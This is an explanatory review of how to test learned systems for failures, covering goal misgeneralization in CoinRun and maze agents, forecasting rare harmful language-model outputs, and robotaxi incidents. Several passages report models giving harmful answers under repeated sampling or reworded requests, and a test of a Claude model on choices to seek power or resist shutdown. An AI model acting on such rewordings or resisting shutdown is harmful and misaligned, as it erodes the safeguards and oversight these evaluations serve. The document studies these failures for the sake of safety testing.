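Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their policy on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The character got the coin in 59.13% of them, but many of the coins lay on the way to the end of the level, where it could get them without seeking them. A crude program that always moved right and jumped at random got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

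Armstrong and colleagues think the trained policy's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the character reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the character. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their policy hit the coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

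Langosco and colleagues also trained policies with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in 2% of them made the failure much less common, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure rate further.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) cautions that such examples show only that this failure can happen when the training and test data are very different, not how common it is in realistic settings. This is fair, and it limits what CoinRun can show about other systems, but it does not affect what the example shows about testing.

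### New levels from the same generator

The original generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end require the same behaviour. A policy that does either will therefore get the same score on new levels from this generator, however many are tested. Any bound calculated from these levels with the rule of three holds only for levels from the same generator.

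*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is mainly about getting AI systems to report what they know, but it includes a formal version of this point, a lemma that training an agent in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

The levels are like the two towns with identical records, except that the unknown is now the policy, which the developer can query. The policy that Langosco and colleagues trained chooses each action from the current image alone, so a tester could still check it offline by editing one screenshot to put the coin behind the character and seeing which way the policy moves.

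One screenshot may be misleading, for example if a wall blocks the way back, so it is better to play whole levels. If the policy gets a moved coin 59.13% of the time, the chance that it gets the coin in all of six such levels is $0.5913^6$, or about 4%. Once a tester has thought of moving the coin, which is the hard part, watching six levels would very probably show the character running past it at least once.

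There was a clue in the network's critic, a second output used during training to estimate how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected this estimate and found that, even in the original levels, the wall at the end seemed to matter more than the coin. A tester with only those levels could have made the same map and become suspicious, much as Pomerleau discovered his network's reliance on the ditch.

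However, the critic does not choose the actions. Further experiments indicated that the part of the network that does had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The map would have given the tester a good reason to move the coin, but it would also have misled them about what controlled the character.

### Features that always occur together

According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this kind of failure requires either training that is not diverse enough or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and stops correlating with it later. A tester could look for such problems by listing the features that always occur together in the training data. In CoinRun, the list would include the coin, the right-hand end of the level and the wall beside the coin. The tester could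 then build levels in which each appears without the others.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues used such a test to separate colour from shape. They trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so the target's colour and shape always went together. They then gave it mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, the policy went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to get there.

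Nothing in the training data makes the gem the wrong choice. Choosing it is a failure only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines, and she may not have had to decide that until she saw the two objects side by side. Listing the shared features would at least have raised that question.

Language models can have the same problem. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $x+y-3$ and asks for any value it needs. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model also did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked unnecessary questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. A person checking the examples could easily have noticed this pattern and tried an expression with no unknowns.

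Such a list is harder to make for camera images or a large collection of text, because the tester can only list features she has measured or thought of. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that always occur together already make 45 pairs.

A list of features that *always* occur together would also miss cases in which the training data contain exceptions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it earned reward for each apple and lost reward if a monster caught it. Shields gave no reward, but they protected the agent from monsters. Each training episode lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present.

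In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained the information needed to avoid this, because the agent had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. But shields were so useful in the first 25 steps that a policy that valued them too highly still did well. Training on 100-step runs, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

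### Equal scores and different models

A tester who cannot think of the right feature might train several models and see where they disagree. This idea is based on underspecification, which means that the training data and held-out score do not determine which of several different models a developer will get. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed (which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data), then compared the resulting models on stress tests for practically important differences.

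Suppose a hospital trains ten models to detect a disease in scans, and all ten are right on 90% of held-out scans. On scans from a new machine, five of them are right 88% of the time and the other five 65%. The hospital could not have told from the held-out scans which five would do better. If all ten had fallen to 75%, the new scans would probably have been harder or different in some basic way. D'Amour and colleagues look for variation between models because it distinguishes underspecification from this more familiar problem.

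Their results suggest that developers can often favour models that behave sensibly on stress tests without losing accuracy on ordinary held-out data. However, developers cannot identify the better model from its held-out score alone.

Disagreement between models is useful only if the training runs produce different rules. Suppose each run independently learns the wrong rule with probability $q$ and the right one otherwise. The chance that $k$ models all learn the same rule is

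$$q^k+(1-q)^k.$$

With five models and $q=0.5$, the chance that all five are of the same kind is about 6%, so the tester will probably have at least one model of each kind. With $q=0.99$, that chance is about 95%, so all five will nearly always be wrong in the same way.

CoinRun seems closer to the second case, because Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several random seeds. They expect policies to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, and moving right is very easy to learn. Models that share this bias can agree even in levels where the coin has moved, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have learned the right goal.

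Some methods therefore force the models to differ. Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier one, DivDis, which gives a single network several outputs. It trains the outputs to fit the same labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled data as independent as possible. Armstrong and colleagues use a similar idea in their own method, ACE, to find different explanations for the reward in CoinRun.

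They collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, without recording any reward. ACE compared these with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at one image representing each candidate and choose the one for getting the coin. After further training on that reward, the policy got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Without a person's choice, a policy trained to maximize the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%.

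Both are clear improvements on 59.13%, but even the better policy missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE is proprietary, and two of the paper's authors, Armstrong and Gorman, work at Aligned AI, the company named on the paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

ACE did not need anyone to label the new levels or describe the two goals in advance. One choice between two images was enough to settle which goal was right. But ACE needed images with the coin away from its training position. Fifty more levels from the original generator would not have helped, because the two candidates would have agreed on all of them. Images from a policy's deployment environment may be easy to collect for a factory robot but impossible to collect beforehand for a system whose own actions will create the new situations.

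### Searching for levels that separate two goals

A developer who controls a simulator can also search for new situations instead of waiting to record them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this approach during training. They first show why a few separating levels may not be enough.

Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels separates the intended goal from a proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

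$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi')-V(\pi)\le\alpha,$$

where $V$ is the average reward over all the levels. If $\alpha$ is 1%, a policy that fails completely whenever the goals differ loses only 0.01 of average reward. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible result may therefore produce this policy, and a held-out score from the same mixture of levels would look almost perfect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three maze games based on earlier experiments. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, which favoured collecting every key. Test levels had many keys and few chests, so a mouse that still collected every key wasted time.

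With levels drawn at random, the policies misgeneralized until the share of training levels that separated the goals reached about 10% in the first and third games and 1% in the second. These thresholds don't carry over directly to other tasks, since 2% helped greatly in CoinRun.

To find the useful levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used programs that look for high regret. A policy's regret on a level $\theta$ is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

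$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the mouse runs to an empty corner, regret on that level is high, so the program keeps the level and trains the policy on it again. A more advanced version also varies these levels slightly to create new ones. Neither version needs anyone to identify the corner as a proxy. A tester could run the same kind of search on a finished policy and record the high-regret levels instead of training on them.

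In the game with cheese in the corner, all the search methods prevented the failure when 1% of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. The strongest version, which edited levels and was given the best possible reward for each, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. The researchers also prove that a policy whose worst regret over all possible levels is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralize badly on any mixture of those levels. The actual searches were less thorough than the proof assumes, and some of the trained policies still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

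The guarantee covers only levels the simulator can produce. When the original generator never moved the cheese, the editing program could prevent the failure only if its edits could move it. So someone had to make the cheese's position adjustable, even without suspecting that it would matter.

This approach also requires knowing how well a perfect policy would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this exactly for small mazes, but in a more complex task the program has to estimate it from earlier attempts. In the game with keys and chests, high rewards were hard to reach by chance on the separating levels, so the estimates were poor, and the editing version using them did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

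The search also needs a correct reward for every level it creates. In the maze with a red line and a yellow gem, a developer who has not decided whether colour or shape matters cannot calculate the policy's regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other approaches may be necessary if all the levels available before deployment fit both goals. They cite work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for each question.

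## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test sample

None of CoinRun's original levels had a moved coin, so testing more of them could not reveal the wrong goal. Other failures can occur in the situations a tester samples from, but too rarely to appear in a sample of ordinary size. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a crash. Two methods use recorded behaviour to reduce the amount of testing greatly. One uses an agent's earlier failures to decide where to test it. The other measures how close a language model comes to failing on each test query and extrapolates to a larger number of queries.

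### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried the first method in two simulators. In one, a car drove along randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid body started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran 30,000 random episodes would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no falls.

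Uesato and colleagues wanted a failure predictor, a function $f(x)$ that gives the probability of failure from a starting situation $x$. The final agent's episodes contained too few failures to train one, but earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, and the training process had already recorded those episodes.

They trained a network on these records to predict whether the agent would fail from the starting situation, how far training had progressed and the amount of any random noise the agent had added to its actions. They left out records from the start of training, when the agent failed very often.

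Suppose that a pose's difficulty and an agent's weakness simply multiply:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ is the difficulty of the pose, $\theta$ identifies the version of the agent, and $h$ is that version's weakness. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The network may be badly wrong about $h$ for the final agent, but this hardly matters for choosing tests, because $h$ multiplies the predictions for all poses by the same number.

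### Steering the test and correcting the result

To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Computing the predictions takes much less time than running the agent.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because a test made up of hard cases exaggerates it. The procedure is as follows:

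1. The tester draws a starting situation $x$ from the usual distribution.
2. She accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise she discards it without running the agent.
3. She runs the agent from each accepted start. If it fails, she counts the failure as $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ instead of 1.
4. She divides the total by the number of runs $T$ and multiplies by $Z$, the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over a large number of ordinary starts.

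With $C_t=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased as long as $f$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail, and using the square root of $f$ gives the lowest variance when $f$ is correct. This is importance weighting again, but it avoids the exponential growth in the baker's coin-toss example because the tester reweights only the starting situation and the final agent runs the whole episode.

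Suppose 1% of poses are hard, and the final agent falls in 1% of runs from these and never from the others, so its failure rate is one in 10,000. The predictor gives 0.25 for hard poses, which is far too high, and 0.0001 for the rest. The tester therefore accepts half the hard poses and 1% of the others, and about a third of her runs start from a hard pose. In 3,000 runs she can expect about ten falls, each of which counts as 2. Since $Z$ is 0.0149, her estimate is 20 × 0.0149 / 3,000, or about one in 10,000. With 3,000 random runs, she would have a 74% chance of seeing no falls.

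The table shows how many episodes the real tests needed. An estimate counts as good if it has a 95% probability of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

| Task | Random testing | Steered testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
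| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five agents, so the reductions are not exact ratios. The reduction is smaller for estimation than for search because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. Finding a humanoid failure by random search would take 77 hours on average, compared with 6 minutes for the steered search plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

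A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the median humanoid agent, this took 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from others, so rerunning them found no failures.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so a developer could not have used it to tell those 36 apart. The version chosen by steered testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice.

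### When the final agent fails in new places

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in situations related to those in which the final agent fails. Suppose that late in training the agent starts to fall every time from one particular pose in 10,000, which earlier versions handled well. The agent's true failure rate is now two in 10,000, but the predictor still assigns this pose a failure probability of 0.0001.

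The tester has an 18% chance of meeting this pose in 3,000 steered runs, compared with 26% in 3,000 random runs. If she doesn't meet it, her estimate is about half the true rate. If she meets it once, that fall counts as 100 and raises the estimate to about six in 10,000. The estimates are right on average, but four out of five testers would report too low a rate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the probability of failure. Their humanoid predictor also assigns higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, although this does not help with a familiar pose that the agent has begun to mishandle. The tester can also run random episodes alongside the steered ones and use the random estimate if those episodes include several failures. This at most doubles the number of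 episodes.

The predictor comes from offline data, but the estimate requires running the final agent. With a real car, that would mean driving in the conditions where a crash is most likely. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) cite the danger of deliberately causing severe failures as a reason to extrapolate from milder results instead.

### Extrapolating from near misses

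*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind developed at Anthropic. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request on most attempts and comply on a few. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability, $p$. Two queries that both led to refusals in a test may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion, and the forecast uses this difference.

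They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier queries. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For the highest scores, they assume that

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

and they fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ queries, the riskiest should have roughly the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives

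$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_{\text{worst}}(n)=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the study of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls off exponentially.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-4}$, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent's magnitude has fallen from 4 to 3, and if the line is straight, it is multiplied by 3/4 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

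| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.05 (forecast) |

With 100,000 queries, even the riskiest would produce the behaviour only 2% of the time. But there is about a 40% chance that at least one answer to the 1,000 riskiest queries would show it. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

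### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues' main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 queries on each written by another model. They tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was by a factor of 900.

Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

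These figures mostly concern the probability of one fixed answer, which a developer can calculate in a single pass through the network. This measure would miss a model giving the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they extrapolated to at most 10,000 queries.

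They also tested whether the method could forecast choices such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They gave a Claude model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. When no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what the model does elsewhere.

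Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice as many as the longest extrapolation they tested.

### Sampling from a less safe version

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues combine the two approaches. To estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a query, they alter its internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

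Each word of an answer multiplies the answer's weight by another factor, so these weights could become as unstable as the baker's. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models and by letting the original model finish answers that the less safe one has started. Words added after the switch don't change the weight.

Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, because plain sampling used 10,000 samples per query, so an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once.

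Repeated sampling alone exposed many failures that a single test missed. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model answered 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies per request.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates from some queries to forecast the worst risk among others, and the forecasts were reliable. But they had split the queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, at random, so nearly every request appeared in both groups. This tests whether the forecasts carry over to new wordings of known requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

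### When the tail is not straight

Schwarzer and Niekum provide the clearest evidence against the straight line. They used real chatbot prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the actual probability for the riskiest of 2,050 other prompts.

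They did not repeat the original test on dangerous substances because that would have meant releasing potentially hazardous material. Their result therefore doesn't directly check the accuracy that Jones and colleagues reported, but it shows that the method can fail in the same direction for a whole group of models.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. One is chance variation in the ten scores that determine the line. With the usual way of plotting those scores, this variation makes forecasts too high on average. The tail can also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

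A third cause is that the test may lack a rare kind of input. They show this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal, which they believe is the first use of the method outside language models. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while 1,920 deployment layouts include about three on average. When the test includes none, the fitted line describes only layouts without many traps, and the forecast is far too low.

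A fixed safety margin would not solve the problem. In another analysis of real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the same kind of offensive reply for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. On average, the forecasts were too low when based on tests of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

They propose training the model itself to reduce the forecast's error. During training, they repeatedly divide the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 on the grid and about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2.

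A forecast can also become more accurate because the model has become more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast error fell while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to more than 0.5. The researchers' main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a risk score. It needs a deployment-sized set of inputs during training, and they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

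### Rare among which queries

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour in stages, without extrapolating a line. They run a set of prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations whose results are at least as severe, and repeat. If three stages each keep 10% of the prompts and 20% of the final set passes the danger threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.2$, or one in 5,000.

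Researchers have estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. This works because length is a matter of degree. Uesato and colleagues had rejected similar methods because their agents either fell or didn't.

However, the prompts are strings of word fragments that a program selects using random numbers, and the probabilities change with the model used to build the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. OpenAI's replays of real conversations come closer to estimating this, but they are less precise for the rarest behaviours.

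Estimators can also be wrong when the distribution is known. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares several estimators' results with known probabilities and finds that one estimator, QLD, overestimates the rarest events the most. Estimators can also fail by returning zero, which could falsely reassure a release reviewer.

Uesato et al. and Jones et al. both assume that deployment cases come from the same distribution as test cases. For the simulated agents, this assumption covers the starting situations, since the agent's actions produce the later ones during the test. For language models, it covers the queries, which users may change after release. Jones et al. note that attackers may adapt to the model and that new abilities may lead people to use it in new settings. In one case that Angell et al. report, a harmless-looking rewording of a request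 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 200 billion to one in 700.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that to allow for such changes, a developer needs to know how much more common queries above any high score could be in deployment than in the test. If they are at most ten times as common, she can forecast for ten times as many queries, which in the earlier example raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 2% to 5%. But she cannot get this limit from the test data for scores higher than any she has seen. Overall similarity between the old and new queries is not enough either, because two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ greatly in their extremes.

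The developer must also have defined the failure in advance, because every score measures closeness to a defined failure. Even a small gap in the definition can leave out many failures. In the password game, the risk score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from a model before training it, 388 of 8,064 replies leaked the password, and in 170 of those the password appeared only after the part the score covered.

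## What robotaxis met on the road after release

Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, also have to define a failure before they can test for it. Cruise, then part of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both had to explain failures that appeared once their cars were driving in cities.

A robotaxi's software is more than a single learned policy. Cruise's car used machine learning to predict where a pedestrian would walk, but engineers had also designed a feature to pull the car over after a collision. A failure can come from either part or from how they interact.

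### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

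| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing on the far side of the junction. The car soon predicts that she will cross its lane in time, and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for her and for a Nissan in the next lane could meet, but it does not consider that they might collide. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
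| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her and afterwards recognises her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers an impact from the side. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet. |
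| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car moved a second time because it misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It could have dragged her up to 100 feet, but a wheel spun against her legs and the software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a stop. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

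Recorded driving could have exposed the start of this sequence, because people cross in front of cars every day. A replay would have shown the car speeding up by 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds the woman was in its lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Collisions between two other road users are rarer, but a tester could have searched the logs for moments when the software predicted that a pedestrian's and another car's paths would meet, and checked whether it then drove more cautiously.

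The dragging would have been much harder to find this way. Hardly any recordings show a person under a car, and if a driver hit someone and then stayed stopped, the recording contains no pullover. Cruise would have had to stage the collision with a dummy or in a simulator. The simulator would also have had to model the sensors' blind spots accurately, because the car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors.

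Pedestrians, hit-and-run drivers and minor collisions were all familiar, but this combination was new. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the car did not need to foresee the exact sequence to treat a person hit a few feet away as a danger. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Koopman cautions that Exponent's report is heavily redacted and that Quinn Emanuel interviewed only people from the company and its contractors.

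Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its recall notice, as quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a car running the software may pull over when it should stay where it is, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

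Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

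Waymo's cars waited for humans who could not answer fast enough, unlike Cruise's car, which had moved without waiting for one. Such delays can develop suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars normally send two. If they send 15 during a power cut, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

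Waymo's cars had met dark traffic signals before, but never so many at once. A recording of one car at one dark signal would show a short pause and a safe crossing, and so would thousands of recordings from different days, because the failure depends on how many cars send requests to staff at the same time. Waymo could still have predicted the failure from its records if someone had considered what would happen if a third of the city lost power. The prediction would have combined the usual rate of requests at dark signals with the number of cars in the city and how quickly staff respond.

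Even this calculation would not have accounted for robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that this happened, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if both the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo paused its service and told its cars to park. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross intersections with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

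### A new prediction method at old school buses

Many American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed correctly but then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to two features. One, already in the software, kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other, which Waymo released on 20 August, was a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

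Neither feature was obviously dangerous alone, and the cars had encountered school buses before. This failure would probably have been the easiest to detect from recorded driving. Both the old and new software keep a car still while it waits at a bus, so a recording stays valid until the new version would drive off. Waymo could have replayed earlier stops through the new software and looked for a command to go. If the fault appeared in 1% of such stops, replaying 300 independent recordings would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. The recall report does not describe such a test.

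Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo taxis by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer complaining that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about its software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it yet.

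A case two months later had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

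A replay of the software alone would have shown no fault here, because the car stopped and sent the right question to Waymo's remote staff. To find this weakness in advance, Waymo would also have had to test the staff, perhaps by showing them recorded scenes and checking their answers.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can break the rule without being cited.

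### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

Waymo's 2026 recalls included two more cases in which a car met a hazard that human drivers know well. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas.

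Floods are rare in driving records, and deep ones are probably rarer, because sensible drivers turn back. Still, a single recorded approach to deep water might have exposed this fault, since the car recognised the hazard and made the wrong decision before entering the water. Waymo first kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a permanent fix.

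The freeway failures were more persistent. Waymo opened its California freeway service in November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

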